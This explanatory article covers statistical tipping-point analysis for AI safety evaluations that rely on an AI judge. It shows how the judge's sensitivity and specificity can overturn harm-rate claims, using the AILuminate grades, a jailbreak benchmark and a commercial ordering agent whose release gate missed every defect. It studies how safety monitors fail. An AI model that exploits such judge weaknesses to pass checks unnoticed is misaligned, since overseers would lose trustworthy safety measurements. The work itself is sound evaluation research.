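# How inaccurate an AI judge must be to overturn a safety conclusion: tipping-point analysis

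## What a judge's flag rate says about the true harm rate

Tipping-point analysis tests a conclusion that rests on imperfect measurement. The analyst works out how inaccurate the measurement would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and the reader can then consider whether it could be that inaccurate. Medical researchers use the method when patients may have been misdiagnosed or trial results are missing. It also suits safety evaluations of AI systems, because many of them use another AI system as the measuring instrument, and nobody knows very well how accurate that system is.

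In a safety evaluation, a developer typically gives a large language model (LLM) several thousand prompts and wants to know what share of its outputs is harmful. Having people read every output is slow and expensive, so a second model, the judge, labels each one harmful or not harmful. The flag rate, p, is the share that the judge labels harmful. The harm rate, θ, is the share that is harmful by the human standard the evaluation is meant to reflect. A developer who announces that fewer than 2% of outputs are harmful is making a claim about θ using p as evidence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes reporting raw judge outputs, with no correction or confidence interval, as common practice.

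### The judge's error rates

Take 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and suppose for the moment that human readers have checked every one of the judge's labels. (Human readers disagree among themselves as well; assume that some agreed procedure has settled those cases.) The counts might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
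| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 0.98. The false positive rate is 1 − Sp, or 0.02. Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, or 0.78. This equals the rate at which the judge flags harmful outputs (80%) minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones (2%). A judge with J = 0 flags both equally often, so its flags give no information about whether an output is harmful.

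This judge labels 97.8% of the outputs correctly, but it flags 2.78% of them, nearly three times the true harm rate of 1%. About seven in ten of its flags are false. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

### From flag rate to harm rate

Flags come from two places. A fraction θ of the outputs is harmful, and the judge flags a share Se of those. The remaining 1 − θ is harmless, and the judge flags a share 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

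p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

and with the numbers above, 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0278. Subtracting θ from both sides shows which way the raw flag rate errs:

p − θ = (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) − (1 − Se)θ

The error in the flag rate is false alarms minus missed harms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the point where the two cancel. The paper counts correct answers as positives, but the algebra is the same when harmful outputs are the positives. The errors then cancel at a true harm rate of θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is 9.1% for the judge above. The flag rate is too high when the true harm rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

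Depending on the judge, a raw flag rate can understate the true harm rate even when harms are rare, as they often are in safety evaluations. A judge with a specificity of 0.999 and a sensitivity of 0.50 reaches its balance point at a harm rate of only 0.2%. If 1% of outputs are harmful, it flags about 0.6% of all outputs, and a developer who treats p as θ will think the model is safer than it is.

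Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The true harm rate is the flag rate minus the false positive rate, all divided by J. In the example, that is (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.01. This formula is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen (1978). Their paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of a disease's prevalence. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, tenfold when J is 0.1. At J = 0 the formula fails, because p is then the same for every θ.

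Lee and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from users' votes on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared it with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's average error directly, without splitting that error into sensitivity and specificity. They proved that the prediction-powered estimate has the smaller variance in large samples, which is a good reason to prefer it when the only goal is the best estimate of θ. The Rogan-Gladen formula is useful here because it includes the judge's error rates explicitly, so an analyst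 can vary them and see how the estimate of θ changes.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for a task, uses a judge that flags too much. Its main results combine mechanically verified violations with the judge's raw flags. It reports corrected figures alongside them as a sensitivity analysis, because the error rates used for the correction come from a pilot audit.

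### One flag rate, many harm rates

In a real evaluation, the developer has only the bottom row of the table of counts. The developer knows that the judge flagged 278 of 10,000 outputs, but not how many of those 278 were harmful. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) explain in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* that a single test leaves three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity), while the data have only one degree of freedom for estimating them. Here is what the same 278 flags imply under different assumptions about the judge.

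| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.78% |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.30% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00% |
| 0.41 | 0.98 | 2.00% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.00% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.56% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | impossible (below zero) |

The evaluation provides no evidence for one possible row over another. If the judge can have any error rates, including those of a judge that flags at random, 278 flags are consistent with every harm rate from 0 to 100%.

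The last row does carry some information, because a judge with a specificity of 0.97 would flag about 3% of harmless outputs and so could hardly have produced a flag rate as low as 2.78%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) maps these exclusions for an observed rate of 30%. In that case, if specificity is above 0.7, sensitivity must be at least 0.3. In general, if a judge does better than chance, its flag rate must lie between its false positive rate and its sensitivity, though sampling error can push the observed rate slightly outside that range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from different reviews as similar or not, set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the raw share fell below the classifier's false positive rate of 3.2%. For rare harms,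 the flag rate constrains specificity much more than sensitivity. A flag rate of 2.78% implies a specificity of at least about 97%, but sensitivity could be as low as 2.78%, and sensitivity determines what share of harmful outputs the judge missed.

Judging more outputs does not correct the judge's errors. At 10,000 outputs, sampling error in the flag rate is about a third of a percentage point either way. A million outputs would shrink it tenfold, but the table would not change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same point about evaluations of LLM systems in general: with a distorted judge, adding tasks makes the biased conclusion more precise but no less biased.

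In theory, asking the same judge about each output three times is enough to separate the harm rate from the error rates, provided the judge does better than chance and its ratings of an item are independent given the true label. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested the independence condition on 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, and it failed in every case because a judge that gets an item wrong tends to get it wrong again. On the part of the benchmark split evenly between correct and incorrect items, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The paper's model that allows for this correlation does considerably better, but if a judge always gives the same item the same rating, no number of repeats can separate θ from Se and Sp.

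A second, different instrument adds data but also adds two more unknown error rates. Joseph and colleagues had results from two tests for a parasitic worm, given to the same 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal. Stool examination flagged 24.7% as infected and a blood test flagged 77.2%, and neither test was accurate enough to establish the true infection rate.

### Measuring the error rates, assuming them, or asking which ones matter

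Since the evaluation cannot supply the judge's error rates, they have to come from somewhere else, or the analyst has to manage without them.

The most direct way to find the judge's sensitivity and specificity is to compare its labels with human labels on a sample of outputs (a validation set). *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a statistical test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit, and allows for uncertainty in the measured error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the error rates together, keeping the error rates inside intervals learned from the human labels. A good validation set is the best solution, but rare harms mean that it needs many human labels. Among 500 randomly chosen outputs at a harm rate of 1%, about five are harmful;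 if the judge catches four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 28% to 99%. Too few harmless examples can also leave specificity uncertain. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV rate from a rapid test from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and most of that uncertainty came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people. The measured rates must also hold for the outputs being evaluated, and a judge validated on one model's writing may do worse on another's.

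A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution, chosen before the data are analysed, that expresses which error rates are likely. Joseph and colleagues consulted a panel of experts, who placed the sensitivity of stool examination between 5% and 45%. Using that prior and the stool results alone, of which 24.7% were positive, they estimated a prevalence of 74%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 98%. The estimate may well be right, but it depends heavily on the panel's judgment. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, show how much the choice of prior can matter. For an antibody survey in which 1.5% of participants tested positive, their 95% interval for the true rate ran from 0 to 16% under a weak prior on how much test accuracy varies between studies, and from 0.1% to 2.1% under a stronger one. They do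 not see this as a reason to avoid priors, because they think any reasonable analysis of those data would rely on outside information, and theirs at least does so explicitly.

Tipping-point analysis searches for the combinations of error rates that would overturn a study's conclusion. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when there is little information about plausible error rates. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that it may be preferable when such quantities are hard to specify in advance. If a developer claims that the harm rate is below 2%, the table of implied harm rates contains two tipping points. When the judge's specificity is 0.98, the claim fails once sensitivity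 drops to 0.41. When specificity is 0.99, it fails once sensitivity drops to 0.90. The claim is easier to overturn at the higher specificity because fewer of the 278 flags can be false alarms.

The method replaces the question of how accurate the judge is with one that a reader can check, which is whether the judge could be inaccurate enough to change the conclusion. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* describes the same approach for patients who never returned their questionnaires. The data cannot establish why the answers are missing, but an analyst can compute how wrong the usual assumption would have to be to change the result. The analyst does not have to defend a prior. A reader who dismisses a sensitivity of 0.41 as absurd is still using an unstated prior, but it is a much smaller commitment. The reader only has to decide which side of a threshold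 the judge falls on, whereas a Bayesian needs a whole distribution, so two readers with quite different views of the judge can use the same result.

A tipping-point analysis does not give the probability that the true value lies in a particular range, as a Bayesian interval does given its model and prior. *The reporting phenotype of penile fracture after collagenase clostridium histolyticum*, a drug-safety study, reclassified increasing numbers of side-effect reports, up to 80, to find where a difference between two groups would vanish. The paper says this exercise "measured fragility" and did not estimate how much misrecording had occurred. Even when the tipping point is distant, a safety conclusion can still be wrong for other reasons, such as test prompts that do not resemble real use.

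Tipping-point analysis suits two kinds of safety conclusion. The first is that a model's harm rate is below a limit, τ. This conclusion fails when the judge's errors could hide enough harm to push the true rate past τ. The second is that model A is less harmful than model B. The judge may be more accurate on one model's outputs than on the other's, which statisticians call differential error, and the conclusion fails when this difference is large enough to reverse the ranking.

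## Certifying that a model's harm rate is below a limit

Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 1% of its outputs are harmful. Suppose also that the developer collects 10,000 outputs and the judge flags 60 of them, a flag rate of 0.6%. Nobody has measured the judge's error rates. The flag rate is below the limit, but the harm rate may not be, because the judge may have missed some harmful outputs.

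A harm rate of 1% means 100 harmful outputs in 10,000. If all 60 flags are correct, the model reaches the limit when the judge has missed another 40. The safety conclusion is therefore overturned if the judge catches 60% or fewer of the harmful outputs. If it catches 75%, it has missed only 20, and the total of 80 is still below the limit.

### The tipping line

That count assumed no false alarms. To allow for them, take the equation for the flag rate, p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ), set the harm rate θ equal to the limit τ, and solve for sensitivity:

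Se* = [p − (1 − Sp)(1 − τ)] / τ

Se* is the tipping sensitivity for a judge whose specificity is Sp. As long as the judge does better than chance, the conclusion that the harm rate is below τ holds when its sensitivity is above Se* and fails when its sensitivity is at or below Se*. With p = 0.006 and τ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Specificity | False alarms if the harm rate is 1% | Correct flags | Tipping sensitivity |
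|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 50.1 | 0.50 |
| 99.8% | 19.8 | 40.2 | 0.40 |
| 99.6% | 39.6 | 20.4 | 0.20 |
| 99.4% | 59.4 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

On a plot of sensitivity against specificity, these pairs form a straight line, the tipping line. Econometricians call this kind of boundary a breakdown frontier. The line is very steep because, at the limit, harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If specificity falls by 0.001, there are about ten more false alarms for every 100 harmful outputs, and the tipping sensitivity falls by about 0.10.

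Perfect specificity is the worst case for the developer's claim because it means all 60 flagged outputs are harmful. If ten of the flags were false alarms, the judge would have found only 50 harmful outputs, and it would need to have missed another 50, rather than 40, for the model to reach the limit.

At perfect specificity, the tipping sensitivity is p/τ, which here is 0.6%/1% = 0.60. At any lower specificity, it is smaller. The developer can therefore report that, sampling error aside, the conclusion holds if the judge catches more than 60% of the harmful outputs. A reader who is confident that it does can accept the conclusion without estimating specificity.

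The summary p/τ is cautious, sometimes very cautious. If the judge's specificity is 99.8%, the conclusion survives down to a sensitivity of about 0.40. The summary can't be used when the flag rate is at or above the limit. With a 2% limit, the judge that flagged 278 of 10,000 outputs gives a ratio of 1.39, but sensitivity can't exceed 1. The developer's claim then depends on some of the flags being false alarms. If specificity is above about 99.2%, the claim fails at any sensitivity, so the developer has to argue that specificity is lower.

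### When the conclusion is that a model exceeds the limit

Now suppose that the judge flags 200 of the 10,000 outputs, and a regulator concludes that the harm rate is above 1%. Only false alarms can overturn this conclusion, because missed harms would push the true rate higher. The fewest false alarms are needed when the judge has perfect sensitivity. If the true harm rate is exactly 1%, such a judge correctly flags all 100 harmful outputs. The other 100 flags are false alarms among 9,900 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of about 1.01%. In this case, the regulator's conclusion fails if specificity is at or below about 98.99%. For a flag rate p and a limit τ, the tipping false positive rate is (p − τ)/(1 − τ), which is close to p − τ when the limit is small.

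This threshold changes very little when the judge is less sensitive. The tipping specificity is 98.79% at a sensitivity of 0.80 and 98.48% at 0.50. So someone defending a "below the limit" verdict on a rare harm mostly has to worry about sensitivity, while defending an "above the limit" verdict requires knowing specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point.

### Drawing and reading the plot

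A single number can summarize the result, but a plot lets readers apply their own beliefs about both error rates. An analyst can draw the plot for the evaluation with 60 flags as follows.

1. Put specificity on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Start the horizontal axis at or just below 1 − p, here 99.4%, and end it at 100%. On an axis that starts at zero, everything of interest would sit in a strip too thin to see.
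2. At each point, compute the implied harm rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula, (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1), and join the points that share a value. These contours are straight lines. They fan out from the point where specificity is 99.4% and sensitivity is 0.6%, at which the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often.
3. Draw the contour for the limit more heavily than the others. This is the tipping line. It meets the right-hand edge at a sensitivity of p/τ. The conclusion holds above the line and fails on or below it.
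4. Shade the region that the flag rate rules out.
5. If there is a validation set, mark its estimate of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with the uncertainty in each.

The implied harm rate rises towards the bottom right of the plot, where the judge misses a lot and almost never raises a false alarm. A few readings from the surface show how it behaves:

| Sensitivity | Sp = 99.6% | Sp = 99.8% | Sp = 99.9% | Sp = 100% |
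|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20% | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| 0.8 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.63% | 0.75% |
| 0.6 | 0.34% | 0.67% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| 0.4 | 0.51% | 1.01% | 1.25% | 1.50% |
| 0.2 | 1.02% | 2.02% | 2.51% | 3.00% |

Step 4 uses the fact that the flag rate of a better-than-chance judge lies between its false positive rate and its sensitivity. With a flag rate of 0.6%, the analyst can shade everything to the left of 99.4% specificity and a sliver along the bottom, where sensitivity is below 0.6%. Excluding the bottom left corner, where these two regions overlap, requires an assumption. The formula gives harm rates between 0% and 100% there, but for a judge that flags harmless outputs more often than harmful ones. The flag rate is consistent with such a judge, and the analyst excludes it only because nobody would knowingly use one.

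For step 5, suppose that people have labelled 50 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs (these numbers are also invented), and that the judge flagged 40 of the harmful ones and two of the harmless ones. Its estimated sensitivity is then 0.80 and its estimated specificity is 99.8%, which implies a harm rate of 0.50%. The 95% intervals are 0.67 to 0.89 for sensitivity and 99.27% to 99.95% for specificity, and the analyst can draw them as a rectangle around the point. The rectangle's left edge lies inside the shaded region because the validation set alone could not exclude a specificity of 99.3%, even though a judge with that specificity would normally have flagged about 70 outputs if none were harmful. The implied harm rate is highest at the bottom right corner, where it is about 0.8%, so the whole rectangle is on the safe side of the line.

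### Sampling error in the tipping point

So far the flag rate has been exactly 0.6%. Another 10,000 outputs from the same model would give a slightly different count, and a run with unusually few flags makes the tipping sensitivity look lower than it should. A simple remedy is to replace p with its one-sided 95% upper bound:

p + 1.645·√[p(1 − p)/n] = 0.006 + 1.645·√(0.006 × 0.994 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0073

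The tipping sensitivity at perfect specificity rises from 0.60 to about 0.73 (0.74 by an exact binomial calculation). The developer should now report that the conclusion holds unless the judge misses about 27% or more of harmful outputs. If the judge misses fewer, a model with a harm rate of 1% would produce 60 or fewer flags only about one time in twenty.

With fewer outputs, the adjustment can leave the claim unsupported. Six flags in 1,000 outputs is the same flag rate, but the exact upper bound is about 1.2%, so even a perfect judge could not support the conclusion. With 600 flags in 100,000 outputs, the adjusted tipping sensitivity is 0.64. Collecting more outputs moves it toward 0.60 but not below it. When the judge flags nothing, p/τ is zero and the adjusted value comes entirely from sampling error.

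The lower bound is the cautious choice for an "above the limit" verdict. With 200 flags, the lower bound is 1.77%, which raises the tipping specificity from 98.99% to 99.22%.

These bounds treat the outputs as independent. If the 10,000 outputs are ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a prompt that elicits one harmful answer will probably elicit several, so the real uncertainty is larger than the bounds imply. An analyst can account for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs.

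Setting the flag rate to its upper bound to allow for sampling error moves the tipping line up, so the bottom right corner of the validation rectangle falls on the line or slightly below it. But that corner represents the case where the flag count and the estimates of both error rates are all off in the unfavorable direction, which is unlikely. A statistical test can account for the three errors jointly.

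### A test that measures the judge first

The certification test of Feng and colleagues does this. It starts from the same equation as the tipping line. Their positives are failures, so the convention matches, although they write TPR for sensitivity, FPR for the false positive rate and α for the limit. They convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flag rate:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

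α′ is the flag rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce. Calculating it means fixing the judge's accuracy at its measured value and solving for the flag rate, whereas a tipping-point analysis fixes the flag rate and solves for the judge's accuracy. For the invented validation set, α′ is 0.2% + 0.798 × 1%, or 0.998%.

The observed flag rate has to be below α′ by a margin that covers the uncertainty. At the 5% level the model passes if its flag rate is below

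c = α′ − 1.645·√[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, n₁ the number of truly harmful outputs in the validation set, and n₀ the number of harmless ones. The three terms under the root are the sampling variance of the flag rate and the contributions from estimating sensitivity and the false positive rate. In the example c is 0.70%, so up to 70 flags would pass, and the model with 60 does. The false positive rate accounts for about 60% of the variance and sensitivity for about 10%, even though the interval for sensitivity looks so much wider. At a limit of 1%, an error of ten percentage points in sensitivity moves α′ by only a tenth of a point, while an error of a tenth of a point in the false positive rate moves it by nearly as much.

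If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the last two terms would vanish and the model could have up to 83 flags. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing these rates the "Oracle Gap", and they prove that judging more outputs cannot close it. With unlimited outputs and the same validation set, the flag rate in the example would still have to be below 0.75%, compared with 0.998% if the error rates were known. Narrowing the gap requires more human labels or outside knowledge about the judge.

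They also tried using outside knowledge to restrict the judge's estimated error rates to an assumed range. The test then certified more of the models whose harm rates were below the limit, and the gain was largest with fewer than about 50 human labels. But if the true error rates lie outside the assumed range, the test can certify unsafe models more often than it should. Choosing the range requires a judgment about the judge's accuracy, similar to the one a reader makes when looking at a tipping point, but this judgment is made before the verdict and is easier to overlook.

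### How well the test works

Feng and colleagues simulated the test with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. With the judge's sensitivity set at 0.95, the test kept wrongful certifications to about the intended 5%, even as the judge's false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.75. But a noisy judge made the test fail to certify more safe models. At a false positive rate of 0.50, it did no better than a test that used only the 100 human labels.

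They then tried their test on real data, drawing new samples 1,000 times for each setting. On two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, small language models labelled each comment, and a failure was a wrong label. On SafeRLHF, a collection of chatbot answers with human safety labels, a failure was an unsafe answer by the model Alpaca-7B. As before, the judge added power when it was accurate and could reduce it when it was not. Prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their test, especially with poor judges. They accept the lower power because their test explicitly estimates the judge's errors.

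To help developers decide whether a judge is worth using, Feng and colleagues derived a condition that divides the plane of error rates into two regions. With many human labels drawn at random, and very many judge labels, the judge improves on the human labels alone if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/θ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − θ) ] / [θ(1 − θ)]

The map has the same two error rates on its axes as the tipping plot, but it shows where a judge saves human effort rather than where a conclusion fails.

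The condition is hard to meet for rare harms because a random sample contains so few harmful outputs. If the true harm rate is 0.5%, the limit is 1% and the judge's specificity is 99.8%, the judge needs a sensitivity of about 0.89 to be worth using. The invented judge has a sensitivity of only 0.80. It can still meet the condition if the developer deliberately finds harmful outputs for the validation set. With 50 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, the left-hand side of the paper's condition for fixed sample sizes must exceed 0.48, and this judge reaches 0.64.

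The guarantee is also weaker when harms are rare. Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method controls wrongful certification in finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks with the square root of each sample size, including the number of harmful outputs in the validation set. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be less precise when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare.

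Suppose the validation set has five harmful outputs, and the judge has a true sensitivity of 0.70 and never raises a false alarm. It will flag all five about 17% of the time. When it does, the formula treats sensitivity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty, and sets the threshold at 83 flags in 10,000. A model exactly at the 1% limit would draw about 70 flags and almost always pass. Overall, such a model would be wrongly certified about 16% of the time instead of 5%. Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases. These would remove this fault, but would make it very hard to certify any model using only five harmful examples.

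### Certificates and tipping points on the same data

An appendix to the paper contains four cases in which the test and a human-only test disagree. These cases show how a certificate differs from a tipping-point report. All four use the same judge and the same small classifier on tweets from the Hate Speech Offensive dataset. The classifier's true error rate is 41%. Each case has its own validation sample of only 25 tweets.

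In one case the limit is 30%, so the classifier should fail. In the validation sample, the judge caught all eight errors but also flagged nine of the 17 correct labels, a false positive rate of 52.9%. Adjusting for these rates raised the limit to 67%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the classifier's labels as wrong, so the test certified the classifier.

A tipping-point plot would have shown two warning signs. First, the flag rate is well above the limit, so the claim can hold only if the judge is fairly bad, wrongly flagging at least 21% of correct labels. Second, the estimated false positive rate of 52.9% lies in the impossible region. A judge that flags 52.9% of correct labels and 100% of wrong ones cannot have an overall flag rate of 44.7%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative error rate. The sample of 25 had overstated the false positive rate. Any certification procedure of this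 kind could easily include a check that the validation estimate is compatible with the flag rate.

In two other cases the limit is 60% and the classifier should pass. The flag rates are 43.5% and 43.8%, and dividing each by the limit gives a real tipping sensitivity of 0.73. The test certified the classifier in the case where the judge had caught 12 of 12 errors and wrongly flagged one of 13 correct labels. It did not certify it in the case where the judge had caught five of six errors and wrongly flagged three of 19 correct labels. Over the four cases the estimated false positive rate ranged from 0 to 52.9%. Feng and colleagues chose these examples because the methods disagreed, so the examples exaggerate how erratic the test is, but they show how much a certificate can depend on a few dozen labels.

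The certificate gives a decision with a stated risk of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A developer with a release deadline needs such a decision, and a tipping point cannot provide one. The stated risk accounts for chance variation in the validation sample, but not for biased human labels or a judge that behaves differently on the outputs that matter. The advantage of a tipping point is that it stays the same when opinions about the judge change. If someone later shows that the judge catches only 65% of errors, a reader can compare that with the tipping point of 73% and see that the worst-case guarantee no longer holds, while a developer with a certificate has to run the test again.

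### The top grade on a public benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a panel of AI judges to grade chat models from "Poor" to "Excellent". According to *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that describes the benchmark, the official test has 12,000 prompts, and a model earns "Excellent" if the judges flag at most 12 of its responses (0.1%). The other grades depend on how the model compares with a reference system.

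The grade refers to flagged responses, but a buyer may well take it to mean that at most 0.1% of responses are truly harmful. Under that interpretation, p/τ is the number of flags divided by 12.

| Flags in 12,000 responses | Tipping sensitivity | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | none is high enough |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

If a model barely earns the grade, any harms the judge missed would put it over the limit unless false alarms offset them. After allowing for sampling error, at most six flags could support the buyer's reading, and six would require a nearly perfect judge. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good result shows only that the tests found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

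False alarms are likely here because the designers tuned the judges to miss as few harmful responses as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms in return. The AILuminate paper identifies judge error as the largest source of error observed and says the resulting uncertainty can span several grades. The threshold for the top grade is 0.1%, so if the judges wrongly flag more than 0.1% of harmless responses, a model that never does anything harmful will usually miss that grade. In an early list of results from MLCommons, none of the 15 systems earned it. Real harms may fully explain this result, but the grades alone cannot show whether they do.

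The consortium later studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) first tested eight open-weight models on 264 ordinary, unmodified prompts, and the judges flagged 11.08% of the responses. Assuming perfect sensitivity, the models' combined harm rate on these prompts is above 0.1% unless the judges' specificity is about 89% or lower, which would mean that they flag about 11% or more of harmless responses.

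That would be a lot of false alarms, though Maple and colleagues report that AI judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. The way the prompts were chosen may have added to the false alarms. A prompt was shortlisted only if the benchmark's judge classified responses from at least two of 12 models as unsafe. Human reviewers then picked the final set, looking for prompts with a clear hazardous objective. This screening finds prompts that elicit harm, but it also favours prompts on which the judge raises false alarms, so the specificity on these 264 prompts could be lower than on the benchmark as a whole.

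## A production judge that flagged nothing

The MLCommons judges probably flag too many responses. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check with the opposite fault. It passed all 100 test conversations in a batch where a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects.

The check belongs to a commercial AI agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions about the products and places the order once the customer confirms it. It is in real use, but the study tested it on generated conversations, called rounds, most with five to nine customer messages. Positives here are defects, such as a phantom item in the cart, rather than harmful outputs, but the algebra is the same.

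Each round produces two automated verdicts. An LLM judge gives a pass or fail on each of three criteria (intent, brand voice and personalization) and can add a free-text note about a suspected bug. Only the gate, a separate pass/fail verdict, can block a release. For the human reference, an analyst read whole conversations and the agent's tool calls, and recorded a "pattern" only when the same fault recurred.

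In the first batch, the analyst found nine patterns, of which the automated system had captured two (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In the second batch, of 100 rounds, the gate caught none of the 23 defects (95% interval 0% to 14%). The title's "one in five" comes from a pooled figure of about 18% across batches.

These counts are rough. According to the paper, the gate made the two catches in the first batch, but the numbering of the rounds suggests that this batch is part of the second, in which the gate failed nothing. The catches may have come from a separate log of low rubric scores. The count of 23 defects also depends on one analyst's reading. In a third batch, a second reviewer tried to refute each of 147 suspected problems and confirmed only 85.

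### Why the gate stayed silent

Over 220 rounds, the judge wrote 125 bug notes, 114 of which described a problem with the cart or order confirmation. Its rubric had no category for such problems, so the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

The gate does not use the judge's scores or notes, so the notes had no effect. It fails a round only if the agent crashes, returns no response or violates a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

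One test customer asks what is in the cart, mentions having just realized they have a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To handle this safely, the agent has to check the items it added several messages earlier for dairy. The judge filed this case under brand voice too. Zhang and colleagues found that the automated system did better on faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language.

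They conclude that the judge often detects the defects, and they propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. That might produce many false alarms. Two annotators who read 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output found defects in 15 and 9 of them, or 16 rounds (20%) between them. The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of its 220 rounds. If defects are about as common in those rounds as in the 80, then even a judge that caught all of them must also have written notes on about 46% of the sound rounds. In seven of the annotators' eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect, so both may have missed others, and the true figure may be lower. Still, the proposed repair could replace a gate that catches almost no defects with one whose specificity is not much above one half.

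### Patterns, defects and rounds

Zhang and colleagues showed how far a judge like this could distort a quality report by applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to a hypothetical gate that flags 10% of rounds. They varied sensitivity from 0.18 to 0.22 and specificity from 0.95 to 1. The implied true defect rate ranged from 29% (sensitivity 0.22, specificity 0.95) to 56% (sensitivity 0.18, specificity 1), about three to six times the reported rate.

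They acknowledge that nobody had measured the specificity. The sensitivity figure was the share of patterns caught, but the formula needs the share of defective turns or rounds caught, whichever unit the flag rate counts. These shares can differ widely. Suppose a batch has 100 defective rounds across nine patterns, and two of the patterns account for 80 of the rounds. A judge that flags only those 80 rounds catches 22% of the patterns but 80% of the defective rounds. With no false alarms, a 10% flag rate implies a defect rate of 12.5% if the sensitivity is 80%, but 45% if the 22% figure is used instead.

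A judge can also catch a larger share of recurring patterns than of individual defective rounds. If a single flag is enough for a pattern to count as caught, a judge that flags only 5% of defective rounds will catch about 23% of the patterns that recur in five rounds, assuming its misses are independent. Veterinary researchers face the same problem when they test individual cows to find out whether a herd is infected. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe converting animal-level error rates into herd-level ones as a challenge.

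The ordering study's list of recall figures also gives the gate's recall by round as 0 of 100, with an upper limit of 3.7%. But the 100 rounds are the whole batch, including sound rounds, so this is an interval for the flag rate. An interval for recall would need the number of defective rounds, and the analyst had counted distinct defects instead.

### What zero flags can support

When a judge flags nothing, p/τ is zero, so the tipping sensitivity has to come from the upper bound on the flag rate.

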